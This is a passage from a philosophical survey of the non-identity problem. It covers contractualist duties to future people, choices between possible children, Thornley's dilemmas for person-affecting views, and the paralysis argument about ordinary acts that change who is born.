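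Martin illustrates the problem with two treatments for a painful disease. Treatment A works better, but treatment B is cheaper and leaves more money for other health services. Each patient is medically suited to only one. Anyone who can take only B has a strong interest in our choosing it. The broad type "future patient" leaves out this interest, so B looks worse because its patients end up less well. Martin concludes that a type description must be narrow enough for the type's reasons to match those of the people it covers. A fitting description of the people who will live after we use up resources would include the fact that they would not otherwise have existed.

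Kumar's supporters can also appeal to uncertainty. If we don't know which treatment suits a patient, then for all we know either could, and choosing B gives her a higher risk of getting no effective treatment. She can object to that risk even if B turns out to suit her. Martin accepts this but denies that it applies to choices about who will exist, because there is no person who, for all we know, could live either with the resources used up or with them conserved.

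The same point weakens Hare's comparison between Tess and a parent. Suppose each of a million drivers has a one in a thousand chance of crashing whatever the rules are, and that a driver who crashes loses 20 points without a seat belt and 5 with one. Tess's rules reduce each driver's expected loss from 0.02 points to 0.005. Every driver therefore had reason to welcome the rules beforehand, including those who later crashed because the rules changed the timing. We can explain why Tess did a good job by saying that she improved actual drivers' prospects, without comparing one victim with another. But Clare's early child had no such prospects before conception.

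Contractualists could resist Martin's conclusion by letting people object on behalf of others of their type. Parfit argued that contractualists should drop the restriction to personal reasons. Martin thinks this would mean abandoning their central idea of justifying our conduct to each person. It would also make the principle harder to distinguish from a judgement about which outcome is better.

Another way is to change the content of the objection. Suppose a factory could not have opened if it had to pay for guard rails, and a worker there loses a hand. She may prefer this to never having had the job, but she still seems to have a complaint about her hand. If Clare's child can complain about the disease in the same way, the complaint is the child's own, but it no longer involves the healthier child Clare could have had.

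### Wrong acts and wronged children

Katz, in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, distinguishes whether an act is wrong from whether it wrongs anyone. In Katz's version of Boonin's story about Wilma, she does not take the pills and has a blind daughter, Pebbles. If she had taken them, she would later have had a sighted son, Rocks.

Katz agrees with Kumar that contractualism can condemn Wilma. A principle requiring the pills would inconvenience parents, but it would spare future children a much greater burden. Since the principle refers to parents and future children in general, it doesn't matter that a different child would exist if Wilma obeyed it. But Wilma wrongs Pebbles only if she can't justify her choice to Pebbles herself. Pebbles is happy to be alive and loves Mozart, and she could reasonably think this outweighs her blindness.

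To show how an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular, Katz describes Abraham, who drives home drunk and narrowly avoids an accident with Bill. Abraham wrongs Bill by putting him at risk. If Bill had stayed at home, Abraham would have acted just as wrongly without wronging him. Pebbles is more like Bill at home, since Wilma's choice affected what kind of child there would be and didn't put an existing Pebbles at risk.

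Rivka Weinberg argues that Pebbles should not count her existence in Wilma's favor, because existence isn't a benefit, since nobody can lack it. Katz finds it arbitrary to hold Wilma responsible for the blindness but not for the music and the love, since Pebbles has all of them only because she exists. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, another contractualist, suggests it is enough that Pebbles *could* reasonably object. Katz replies that we have to weigh all the relevant reasons together. An unconscious patient could object to being cut open without consent, but a surgeon who does it to save the patient's life doesn't wrong them.

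Katz therefore thinks that contractualism leaves it unclear whether Wilma wrongs Pebbles, though it can still imply that she acts wrongly. That might be enough for a constraint. Abraham may not drive drunk even on an empty road, and he can comply by walking. But we have that rule because a drunk driver might kill someone on the road. A rule against creating Pebbles when Rocks was possible doesn't protect Pebbles from anything. If Wilma owes it to nobody to take the pills, it is harder to explain why she shouldn't skip them to stop several other parents from skipping theirs.

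### Other ways to ground duties to future people

In *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, Hurley and Weinberg (2015) argue that we wrong people by violating their claims on us, whether or not we make them worse off. They compare this with the law of negligence. If I pollute your drinking water and you fall ill, it makes no difference whether you had been born when I polluted it. An airline that discriminates against a passenger by refusing to let her board wrongs her even if the plane then crashes and kills everyone on it.

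But the passenger already had a claim to fair treatment, so we still need to know what claim Clare's child has against her. Hurley and Weinberg don't set a standard of care for parents, but they say it will depend partly on whether the parent could easily do better for future people. Doing better for "future people" will often mean having different ones, so the standard includes a wide comparison. This doesn't mean that parents must do the best they can. Hurley and Weinberg note that many people would reject "do the best you can for future people" as too demanding, because it ignores the interests of people alive now.

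In *A Deontological Approach to Future Consequences*, Gardner relies on causation instead. In Gardner's example, a new technology produces a chemical that people can store safely for only two hundred years. It then leaks and gives many people cancer. These people would not have existed if nobody had used the technology, and their lives are worth living.

Gardner says that a state of affairs is a harm for you if you would have been better off in some respect had you existed without it. The technology causes the victims' cancer, which is a harm, but is only a background condition of their existence, as oxygen is a background condition of a struck match catching fire. On Gardner's view, a benefit that an act doesn't cause can't justify a harm that it does cause, so the victims' worthwhile lives don't excuse the people who used the technology.

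This account compares each victim with how that same person would have fared without cancer, instead of using the wide comparison. Conception is a little different, because Gardner thinks parents do cause their child to have a worthwhile life. A mother who conceives during a temporary illness that damages her child's health therefore both benefits and harms the child, but the harm generally counts for more.

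By the same reasoning, Sarah and Clare both have a reason not to conceive a child with the disease. To distinguish them, Gardner could say that Clare has less excuse because she can have a child without causing this harm. This explanation depends on Clare's alternatives, but not on how much better off the other child would be. Gardner's definition of harm is also very broad, since nearly everyone has some ailment they would be better off without. A strict ban on causing such harms would forbid almost all conception, but Gardner claims only that there is a reason against causing them.

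In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) argues that distant future people already have rights, as "expected persons" who are sufficiently likely to exist. If we spend resources on trivial benefits for ourselves instead of limiting the climate damage that people would face in two thousand years, Floris thinks we wrong those people now, even if somebody repairs the damage a century from now. Floris thinks we can respect people who don't exist yet, much as we can respect the wishes of the dead.

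These present rights are weaker than ours. Floris argues that being likely to become a person matters only because being a person matters, and that something valued for the sake of something else is less valuable than that other thing. When the interests at stake are equally serious, we should therefore favor people alive now, for example by feeding the malnourished. But future people's interest in avoiding severe climate damage outweighs our interest in trivial benefits.

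Floris uses Kumar's idea of types to deal with the non-identity problem, so Martin's objections apply here too. But Floris doesn't use the wide comparison to decide how much we owe. The rights include a sustainable environment and sufficient material resources, and a person can have these even if someone else would have had more. In the case of the three energy policies, these rights alone would not require the government to choose C over A if a welfare of 50 was enough.

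### Whether a type can demand the best

A claim held by a type is a poor basis for a side constraint. In the case where the doctor could implant one 40 to stop her colleagues from implanting five, all six children belong to the type "future child". If the type holds the claim, the doctor seems to serve that claimant better by breaching the claim once than by allowing five breaches. Parfit objected that treating different possible children as one "general person" ignores the separateness of persons, which Nozick used to justify constraints.

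If the particular children hold the claims instead, the doctor can owe something to her own couple's child that she doesn't owe to the others. That fits the structure of a constraint, but we then have to answer Martin and explain how the child could have such a complaint on its own behalf. A duty based on the doctor's role avoids both problems, because it limits what she may do for her couple whether or not their child has a complaint. So it can support a real constraint, though probably one that is easier to override than the constraint against killing.

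This leaves open how much the rule requires. According to Katz, Kumar's principle for parents requires those responsible for a child's welfare not to let her "suffer serious harm". This minimum standard would allow the couple with ten healthy embryos to implant any of them. But the type "future child" would also fare better if parents always chose the best embryo. If we ask only whether the couple may implant the 79, the type has an objection worth one point, and the couple may have nothing to set against it.

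Contractualists can avoid this result because they assess general principles instead of single choices. A principle that required every couple to implant the best embryo would oblige them all to test, compare and rank their possible children, including couples who strongly prefer not to. Those couples could reasonably reject it when the gain to the child is small. They would have a much weaker case against a principle that ruled out only serious and easily avoidable illness. The minimum standard therefore depends on how much the stricter principle would burden parents. If testing were free and no parent minded ranking embryos, the one-point objection might be enough to require choosing the 80.

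## A parent who may also have no child, or who chooses in two steps

The couple with ten embryos had already decided to have one child. Many people are still deciding whether to have any, and most of us think it is permissible to decide against it, even if the child would be happy. To fit with this view, a wide prohibition has to forbid having a happy child when a happier one is available, yet permit having no child, which creates no happiness. Mogensen (2019), in *Staking Our Future*, doubts that anyone can explain this combination.

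In Mogensen's example, Hiroko has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind, but if she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers welfare, and invites readers who disagree to substitute a condition that does. Southan, in a 2022 *Summary* of the paper, gives a simpler version in which Hiroko can have a mildly happy child, a different and gloriously happy child, or no child, and will be equally content whichever she chooses. Suppose the mildly happy child's lifetime welfare would be 20 and the gloriously happy child's would be 90.

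The argument compares the options two at a time. Hiroko could permissibly have the child at 20 if her only alternative were having no child, and she could permissibly have no child if her only alternative were having the child at 90. So it is hard to see why having the child at 20 would be wrong when all three options are open.

Permissions don't always chain together in this way, so Mogensen doesn't present this as a proof. For example, you may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch to attempt a very dangerous rescue, and you may play video games all afternoon instead of attempting the rescue. But you may not break the promise to play video games. Mogensen claims only that such cases need explaining, and that nobody has a good explanation for Hiroko's.

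Hiroko would be equally content without a child, and it still seems that she may have the child at 20 when the alternative is childlessness. So this permission does not seem to depend on childlessness being a great sacrifice. It also doesn't help to say that the child at 90 makes the outcome better, because a happy child plausibly makes the outcome better than no child does, and we don't conclude that Hiroko must have one.

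The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggests that having the blind child is wrong because Hiroko could create similar benefits without a similar harm. Mogensen replies that a doctor who can save only one of two patients need not choose the one who would recover without pain. But both patients already exist and have a claim to be saved, which may be why the doctor can choose either, as Pummer argues about a similar case. Neither of Hiroko's possible children has such a claim, and this weakens Mogensen's reply.

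A closer parallel is a rescue that Pummer discusses, in which you can save nobody, one stranger, or two, and saving one requires the same great sacrifice as saving both. You may save nobody, but you may not save only one, although that would be permissible if you couldn't save both. So forbidding the middle option can be coherent. But in the rescue we can explain why that option is forbidden by pointing to the stranger you left to die for no reason, whereas Hiroko abandons nobody if she has the child at 20.

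### Reasons that justify and reasons that require

Mogensen's own explanation of Hiroko's freedom relies on the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between two kinds of strength a reason can have. A reason has justifying strength if it can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, and requiring strength if it can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. A reason can have a lot of one and little of the other. The chance to save a life at great personal risk can justify breaking a promise, but it can't require you to give up an afternoon of video games. A promise to a friend can require that, though it matters much less than saving a life.

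On what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, the fact that a child would have a good life is a purely justifying reason to create the child, which means it never requires anyone to do so. The strength of this reason is proportional to how good the life would be. Hiroko therefore has more reason to have the child with welfare 90 than the child with welfare 20, and it would be better if she did, but she may have either or neither.

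The difference between the children can still affect what Hiroko may do. Suppose that having a child would mean breaking a promise, and that the promise has a requiring strength of 50 on the same scale as the children's welfare. Only the child at 90 would justify breaking it, so Hiroko could have that child or none. But the promise would rule out the child at 20 even if the happier child were not available.

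In an extended version of Mogensen's view, the fact that a life would not be worth living does have requiring strength, so Hiroko may not create a miserable child without a strong justification. This helps answer an objection that Risberg, in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, makes to Boonin, who also thinks that people may create the worse-off of two children. Risberg argues that Boonin's reasoning would equally permit creating a child whose life is not worth living instead of one whose life is well worth living. Mogensen's extended view forbids this, since there is a requiring reason against creating the miserable child and nothing justifies doing so.

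If Mogensen is right, a wide prohibition doesn't collapse into a demand to maximize welfare, but only because it no longer prohibits much, and it would forbid nothing in ordinary decisions about having children. Creating a better-off child instead would be better but not obligatory, so the couple with ten embryos may implant any of them, and Clare may conceive the child who will die at forty. The comparison between possible children presumably still matters when every option is a life not worth living, since the requiring reason against creating a life of terrible suffering is stronger than the reason against creating a slightly bad one.

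### A duty to the long-run future

Mogensen uses Hiroko to answer a much larger claim. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that in a wide range of decisions, the option with the best prospects overall is the one with the best prospects for the far future. They also think we ought to choose that option, because when enough is at stake, constraints and personal permissions become insignificant by comparison.

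Mogensen denies that high stakes always have this effect. Many philosophers think we should interrupt a World Cup broadcast to free a man from painful electric shocks, however many viewers would miss the match. Yet if small pleasures add up, a large enough audience would make it better to leave him there.

He then turns to the kind of benefit that Greaves and MacAskill emphasize, which is raising the average welfare of a future population whose size stays about the same. They focus on this because people dispute whether it is good to add happy people. Almost anything we do to raise average welfare will also change who exists, so we would be replacing a less happy population with a happier one, as Hiroko would if she chose the child at 90. If she has no duty to do so, it seems we have none either.

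One could object that Hiroko's choice involves one child, while ours may involve trillions. Mogensen responds by supposing that she faces the same choice repeatedly. If she may have the child at 20 once, she may presumably do so every time, and she may resolve in advance to do so. Each choice forgoes 70 points of welfare, so a million choices forgo 70 million, and the loss can be as large as we like without creating a duty.

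The weak step is the inference that the resolution is permissible because each choice is. A well-off person may decline to give to charity today, or on any other given day, but it doesn't follow that she may resolve never to give. Someone who believes in a duty to the far future could say that Hiroko's resolution is wrong even though none of her individual choices is, but they would then need a rule about whole plans.

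Mogensen also thinks that the intuition against Hiroko is weakest in the cases that matter here. People tend to say she should avoid having a child with a disability, but not that she should wait a year to have one with unusually sharp senses. Future people will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so most improvements to their average welfare would be more like giving a child sharper senses than like avoiding a disability.

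His conclusion still gives the far future an important role. Southan explains that the value of a better future might justify neglecting some duties to people alive now, though it doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

### The case for requiring the happier child

Parfit's principle is that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some other act has no moral flaw. By this principle, Hiroko acts wrongly if she has the child with a welfare of 20, because she would be just as content with the child with a welfare of 90, and having that child would wrong nobody.

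But the principle seems to imply that having no child is wrong too. Parfit counts a life worth living as a benefit to the person who lives it, so having the child at 20 forgoes 70 points of benefit and having no child forgoes 90. If a loss of 70 makes things go "much worse", so does a loss of 90. Parfit could avoid this by limiting the principle to same-number cases, but Mogensen would then ask what justifies the limit.

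Hiroko's choice is easier to explain if we drop the assumption that she would be equally content with or without a child. Raising a child is usually a great burden, which could excuse her from having one. But if she was going to take on that burden anyway, it wouldn't excuse her from having the happier child, just as the burden of a rescue doesn't excuse saving one stranger instead of two. This explains most real decisions, but not why Hiroko may remain childless when parenthood would be no burden to her. People who find it obvious that she may do so need another account.

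Pummer offers one, applying the same distinction between kinds of reason separately to the good and bad parts of a life. The suffering in a life gives us a requiring reason not to create that life, even if it is well worth living. The happiness in it gives us a reason that can permit creating it, but only to the extent that the alternative would contain less happiness. Suppose Amy would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering, while Bobby would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering. Amy's happiness is enough to permit creating her instead of nobody, but not instead of Bobby, who would have just as much happiness. Creating her is therefore wrong when we could create Bobby instead.

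If neither life contains any suffering, Pummer thinks we may create Amy with forty happy years instead of Bobby with sixty. He suspects that people who disagree fail to imagine a life without even mild boredom. When both lives contain six months of suffering, he adds a principle under which Bobby's extra happiness weakens the reason against creating him, so creating Amy instead is again wrong.

This restores much of the wide prohibition but also brings back the problem of collapse. Suppose a parent could have any one of ten children, who would be equally happy but suffer for different lengths of time, from one month to ten. On Pummer's view, she may have only the child who would suffer for one month, or no child. If the ten would suffer equally but differ in happiness, she may have only the happiest, or none. She might have more freedom when one child would have both more happiness and more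 suffering than another, but Pummer leaves that case open. Since nearly every real life contains some suffering, a parent who has decided to have a child would often have to choose the best available.

### Adding a third option

Thornley (2024), in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues against every view that permits us, all else being equal, either to create happy people or not to. One half of the argument is about views, such as Mogensen's, that also let us create the less happy of two people. On these views, we may create Amy with a barely good life (welfare 1) instead of Bobby with a wonderful life (welfare 100). Thornley then adds the option of creating both with mediocre lives, and calls the resulting case Expanded Non-Identity.

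| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | Never exists |
| Bobby alone | Never exists | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

If we may still create Amy alone, then we may reject creating both her and Bobby, even though that is better for Amy, adds only another person with a good life, and makes everyone equally well off. A defender might say that creating both would harm Bobby, who could have had 100. Thornley replies that this is harm only in a technical sense, in which giving a stranger £10 harms them if you could have given £11. Even if this harm counts, it is a reason to create Bobby alone, not Amy alone.

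If instead we may create both, then we may reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 just to add someone with a mediocre life. Total welfare would fall from 100 to 20, so even total utilitarianism forbids this, though critics often accuse it of sacrificing people's welfare to increase the population.

If we may do neither, we have to create Bobby alone. But we were permitted to create Amy alone when creating both was impossible, so adding an option that we may not choose has made another option wrong. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waiter mentioned that there was also cherry.

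Pummer's principles seem to have this last result if the lives contain no suffering. They include a requiring reason to create the same person with more happiness rather than less. This reason counts against creating Amy alone, since she could have had 10, and against creating both, since Bobby could have had 100.

In June 2024, a commenter called MichaelStJules replied that the pie story is misleading. We can't think why cherry pie would matter to someone choosing between apple and blueberry, but the third option matters here because it means that Amy could have been better off. This explanation makes the verdict less mysterious, but it implies that Amy's complaint about having 1 instead of 10 should lead us not to create her at all, which does nothing for her.

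A wide prohibition avoids the problem. It forbids creating Amy alone even when the only alternative is creating Bobby alone, so adding the third option doesn't change the verdict.

### Two levers

The other half of Thornley's argument is about views that require us to create Bobby in a straight choice between him and Amy. Imagine two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy at welfare level 1. Pulling the right one prevents the creation of Bobby, who would otherwise exist at level 100. If someone has tied the levers together, we can pull both and get Amy alone, or pull neither and get Bobby alone. A wide prohibition forbids pulling both.

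In Two-Shot Non-Identity, the levers are separate. We first make a final choice about whether to create Amy, then choose whether to create Bobby. Each choice is between creating one happy person and creating nobody, so we seem free to choose either option each time. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, we end up with the same result that was forbidden before.

Thornley derives a contradiction as follows:

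1. Pulling both levers is wrong when they are lashed together.
2. If the lashing makes no moral difference, pulling both is also wrong when they are separate.
3. If creating Amy was permissible, the wrong must lie in pulling the right lever afterwards.
4. If past choices make no moral difference, pulling the right lever is wrong even when we haven't created Amy.

It follows that we must always create Bobby, although we were supposed to be free not to. A defender of the wide prohibition therefore has to reject one of the assumptions.

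If the lashing does matter, people can avoid the prohibition by splitting a forbidden act in two. The rule might then fail in the kind of case that inspired it, because unless Clare is limited to one child, she can conceive now and decide separately, later on, not to have the healthier child. Thornley considers Olle Risberg's reply that cutting the lashing adds the options of creating both people and creating neither, which makes it permissible to create Amy alone. But then it should also be permissible to create Amy alone when there are four buttons, one for each outcome. Someone who objects to choosing Amy over Bobby is unlikely to accept that.

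Perhaps, then, creating Amy was wrong because it made it possible to end up with Amy alone. This view would forbid parents from having a happy child whenever they might later have a happier one, even if they could have both. Thornley points out that they would have to wait until they were best able to give a child a good life. The result is even odder if Amy's welfare would be 99.

A defender could say that the first step is wrong only when the agent intends not to create Bobby. But Thornley doubts that intentions can make an act wrong, especially an intention not to create someone, which is supposed to be morally neutral. This reply would also mean that an agent who created Amy intending not to create Bobby, then changed her mind and created him, had still acted wrongly.

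The remaining possibility is that creating Amy makes it wrong not to create Bobby. If a friend asked you whether to have a second child, you would then need to know how happy the first was. If the first was less happy than the second would be, your friend would be required to have the second. If your friend had once declined to have an even happier child, having this one would be forbidden, even if its life would be wonderful.

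Past acts can limit what we may do now, as promises do. But a promise matters to the person who received it, whereas Amy's life is already settled and Bobby's would be the same whether or not Amy existed. Thornley notes that Hare's concern for "my child" can't explain the obligation either, because the agent is no longer choosing which of two people will be her child. The obligation also differs from typical side constraints, because the agent can no longer comply by holding back.

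### Single acts or whole plans

Thornley also posted a shorter version of the argument online, as EJT (2024), in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*. In an April 2024 reply, MichaelStJules suggested judging all the available sequences of choices in advance. On this approach, before we touch either lever, a plan to create Amy alone is wrong because we could create Bobby alone. Once Amy exists, we can no longer create Bobby alone, so we are free not to create him. If we made a mistake, we made it before creating Amy, by not committing to create Bobby.

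EJT asked why we should have to make this commitment, given that it isn't better for Amy and that calling it better for Bobby would suggest we must always create him. MichaelStJules answered that it is better "for people", in a wide sense that doesn't refer to anyone in particular. He accepted that the verdict might then depend on whether the levers are lashed together, but didn't find this very objectionable.

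A rule about plans leaves us plenty of freedom when there are two levers. *Repugnance and replacement* describes a two-step procedure based on the work of the economist Partha Dasgupta. We first rule out any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of people, then choose what is best for those who will exist whatever we do. Here the procedure rules out only creating Amy alone, so we may create Bobby alone, both or neither.

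The freedom shrinks as the number of choices grows. Suppose the couple with ten embryos consider them one at a time over many years, and can implant or discard each without affecting the others. They have 1,024 plans to choose from, ranging from no children to ten. A rule about single acts permits every plan, because each decision is between one happy child and no child. The table shows the results of applying the earlier rules to whole plans, comparing only families of the same size and matching their children from best off to worst off.

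| Rule | Permitted plans out of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| Any rule that compares only the options in a single decision | 1,024 |
| No child below 60 if an unused embryo scores 60 or above | 259 |
| No child more than 10 points below the matching child in another plan | 208 |
| No child below the matching child in another plan | 11 |

The strict rule permits one plan for each family size. If the couple want three children, they must have the ones whose welfare would be 80, 79 and 77. The rule doesn't require them to maximize total welfare, because they can decide how many children to have, but it does require them to have the best-off possible children for the number they choose. A decision that involves no replacement on its own involves many once we count everything else the couple could do, because every later opportunity adds possible replacements and the strict rule applies to all of them.

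The 10-point margin and the threshold of 60 still permit hundreds of plans, but they can become very demanding if the couple implant the 41 first. Under either the strict rule or the 10-point rule, they must then have all ten children. Under the threshold rule, they must have at least eight more. If the obligation lapses once the first child exists, as MichaelStJules proposes, they can stop at one. But then a couple who sincerely planned to have ten children, and changed their minds after the 41, would have only the worst-off of the ten possible children without ever breaking the rule.

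Another commenter, Lukas Gloor, proposed a less exact standard: people must take easy steps to consider the interests of those they might create. Someone who could avoid a serious illness in her child by waiting a few months ought to wait. A twenty-year-old who wants a child now need not wait fifteen years for a technology that would make the child much happier, though waiting would be commendable. The standard applies to each choice separately, and its requirements depend on both the effort involved and the gain in welfare. Under it, the couple would be wrong to implant the 41 first if they wanted only one child and could just as easily have taken the 80 from the same freezer. But they would also be wrong to implant the 79, unless the standard exempted small differences in welfare.

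## A drive to the shop that changes who is born

Hiroko, Clare and the couple with ten embryos know that they are choosing who will exist. People also accidentally change who will exist, through acts as ordinary as driving to the shop. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) claim that the usual constraint against doing harm forbids almost everything we do because of these side effects. A wide prohibition can avoid this conclusion by comparing the whole population that would exist if we drove with the one that would exist if we stayed at home. But we then have to ask which population would fare better, and the prohibition may require us to bring that one about.

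A car on the road slightly speeds up or slows down other people's journeys, and some of those people will conceive a child later that day. A typical ejaculation contains 200 million sperm, so a delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which child is conceived.

*Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris 2020) estimates that anyone who affects one day in the lives of 7,500 people has probably changed the timing of a conception. MacAskill's figure in the interview is 70,000 days, and the figure in MacAskill and Mogensen's paper is 700,000. Even on the highest estimate, MacAskill and Mogensen think a single drive carries a significant risk of changing a conception. A small change to one day of someone's life also tends to change the days that follow.

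The new child grows up and affects other people's journeys, which changes who else is conceived. According to Wiblin and Harris, after 100 or perhaps 200 years basically everybody alive will be someone who would not have existed without the drive. Some of these people will cause accidents. The average American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and three in every thousand accidents involve a death, so roughly one motorist in a hundred is eventually in a fatal accident. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that a trip to buy milk may eventually cause hundreds or thousands of deaths, perhaps even millions, though it probably prevents about as many.

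### Why the lives saved don't make up for the lives lost

A consequentialist can let the deaths caused and the deaths prevented cancel out. Southan lists six assumptions that together stop many other people from doing so:

1. Doing harm is worse than allowing an equal harm.
2. The reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason for conferring an equal benefit.
3. Allowing someone to receive a benefit is as good as conferring it.
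4. The indirect, long-run effects of an act matter more in total than its immediate effects.
5. We can't assume that everyday acts cause significantly more benefit than harm.
6. If we sit still, we merely allow the far future to happen.

A case from Foot shows why a constraint needs more than the claim that doing harm is worse than allowing it. You are driving a jeep along a narrow path to save five people from the tide, and you can reach them only by running over someone on the path. Most people think you must stop. But driving on would also benefit five people, so the constraint must include the claim that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason for conferring benefits. You have no similar extra reason to confer benefits yourself rather than let someone else do it. If you could save one person with a vial of medicine, or let somebody else use it to save five, you should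 hand it over.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare driving to rolling enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and you get a dollar either way. People who accept the usual constraint should refuse to roll, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing. Driving to the shop is a similar gamble that affects many more lives.

Suppose that driving causes 100 injuries and prevents 100 others, all 150 years from now. Whether or not we drive, 1,000 people will be alive then, of whom 100 will suffer an injury and have a lifetime welfare of 60, while the other 900 will have 80. Suppose also that a harm we do counts twice as much as a benefit or a harm we allow.

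Driving scores −4,000 for the injuries it causes and +2,000 for those it prevents, a total of −2,000. Staying at home scores −2,000 for the injuries we allow and +2,000 for the ones that don't happen, a total of 0. If the shopping is worth 5 points to the driver, driving still scores far lower than staying at home. The same reasoning applies to almost anything we do, which implies that we should do as little as possible. Even retreating to a bomb shelter would involve travelling there and buying provisions. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and think it shows that something is wrong with the usual view of harm.

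### Matching the injured

On a strictly narrow view, the drive causes fewer harms, since nobody whose existence depends on it can be worse off because of it. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many philosophers reject this account of harm. They add that hundreds or thousands of years would pass before everyone affected by the drive owed their existence to it, and until then it will injure people who would have existed anyway.

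A wide prohibition removes the limit, because it counts people as harmed if they are worse off than their replacements. This does not make the paralysis worse. If we line up the two populations from best off to worst off, as with the energy policies, the 900 uninjured people in one match the 900 in the other, and the 100 injured people match the 100 injured. Nobody is worse off than their replacement, so there is no harm to count double, and we may either drive or stay at home.

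This result depends on matching people across the whole population. In the fertility hospital, the rule forbade the sixth doctor to implant a 40 only because we matched each child with the other child the same couple could have had. Suppose we match within families here too. The drive delays a couple, so instead of a son who would never have had a serious accident, they conceive a daughter who will have one. Her welfare is 20 points lower than his would have been, so the driver has done harm, and preventing an injury in another family doesn't cancel it. The rule therefore forbids the drive if we match within families. If we match across the population, it permits the drive but also requires the doctor to implant the 40. A defender could appeal to the doctor's role, since the driver has no similar duty to strangers, but then the duty comes from the role rather than the prohibition.

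Matching across the population can also permit too much. Suppose someone disarms a bomb that would have killed one person 150 years from now and plants another that will kill a different person on the same day. If the two victims would lose equally, this does no harm under the wide rule. We could add an ordinary ban on injuring people, but then each of the 100 injuries that the drive causes would count against it, which was the original problem.

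People alive today raise a further problem, because we can't match them with anyone else. If the drive leads to an accident that injures one of them in thirty years, the Harm Minimizing View adds this loss to the others and permits the drive if total losses would be the same without it. A side constraint that rules out trading one person's injury for another's would forbid the drive.

### Staying at home as a refuge

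The wide rule permitted both options because the numbers were equal. The table shows what happens if they differ by one injury.

| Later injuries if we drive | Later injuries if we stay at home | Permitted if the rule covers only what we do | Permitted if it also covers what we allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | Either | Either |
| 100 | 99 | Staying at home | Staying at home |
| 99 | 100 | Either | Driving |

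If the rule also covers what we allow, it always requires whichever option leads to the better future. If it covers only what we do, we can always comply by staying at home, as with an ordinary side constraint.

Driving and staying at home rarely lead to exactly the same number of injuries. Suppose there are 200 possible injuries, and each independently has an even chance of happening only if we drive or only if we stay at home. The totals are equal about 6% of the time. Driving leads to more injuries about 47% of the time, and to fewer equally often. Greaves makes the general point in *Cluelessness* that the effects of an act don't cancel out just because there are many of them. Their combined size tends to grow with their number.

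Real populations also differ in more than one respect. As with energy policies that affect many people, the drive will almost certainly leave somebody worse off than their replacement, even if it leads to fewer injuries. So unless it added up gains and losses, a strict rule that covers only what we do would require us to stay home almost as often as the original argument does.

The refuge also depends on whether sitting still counts as allowing. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move, you can kill them by lying still. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed that, roughly, we make something happen when most of the other ways we could have moved would have prevented it. Staying still is only a small part of what we could do, so on his view we would make a future happen if it depended on our staying still.

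MacAskill and Mogensen answer that a whole course of history may depend on our stillness even though no single event in it does. They also doubt Bennett's account. Suppose a man lies daydreaming while dust settles on an electrical circuit and sets off an explosion that kills someone. Any movement would have disturbed the dust, but he seems only to have allowed the death. They admit they are not totally confident about this part of their argument.

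Unruh thinks that if staying at home also counts as doing harm, the agent should minimize the harm, and that this would be extremely demanding in practice. MacAskill suggests in the interview that we might be permitted to do whatever is least wrong. Both answers avoid paralysis by adopting a maximizing rule.

### When nobody's risk goes up

Unruh has a different solution, which accepts that driving does harm while staying at home only allows it. In one of Unruh's cases, a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge is likely to fall soon. Ann swaps it for an identical rock that is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. If the new rock hits a car, Ann will have caused the crash. But she hasn't increased any motorist's risk, whereas placing a rock on an empty rail would have.

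In another case, an official must organize an urgent mass vaccination. Two stores of vaccine each contain some contaminated vials that will cause the disease. Using the second store would mean less paperwork and would change who falls ill, without changing anyone's chance of getting a bad vial. Unruh thinks the official is permitted to use the second store, even though some people will catch the disease who would otherwise have stayed healthy.

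Driving is similar, because for any distant injury, the drive is as likely to prevent it as to cause it. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Unruh's later article, states that if an act doesn't increase anyone's prior risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In the example with 100 injuries, we would then no longer count twice the injuries that driving causes. Driving would score 0, the same as staying at home, so the driver could go shopping.

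This defends the driver against the objection about people alive today without matching them to anyone else. It also seems to work for people whose existence depends on the drive, because each possible person has the same tiny chance of existing and suffering an injury whether we drive or not. Someone who denies that merely possible people can face risks should also agree that we haven't raised their risk.

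MacAskill and Mogensen object to a related reply, which permits any act that gives nobody worse prospects overall. They describe a community considering whether to buy an AI-controlled ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone's chance of survival would improve, yet buying it seems wrong for the same reason that driving the jeep over someone does. In the 2020 interview, MacAskill called this reply the most promising one but thought it would take its supporters much closer to consequentialism. They might, for example, have to accept a lottery that killed people at random and used each victim's organs to save five others.

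Unruh answers that we should look at the risk of each particular harm instead of people's overall prospects. The ambulance raises everyone's risk of being run over, even though it lowers their risk of dying for lack of treatment. If we consider only its distant effects, a drive to the shop raises neither risk.

The answer depends on how finely we distinguish harms. If "dying after a road accident" is one kind of harm, the ambulance may reduce the risk of it, and the principle no longer explains why buying the ambulance is wrong. If "injury by someone who exists because of this drive" counts as a kind of harm, the drive increases the risk of it, and the paralysis returns. The second description is plainly contrived, but the first isn't, so Unruh needs a principled way to classify harms. Unruh's reply is still probably the best one for someone who wants to keep an ordinary constraint, since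 it also explains why swapping the rocks is less serious than placing a new one.

### Living for the far future

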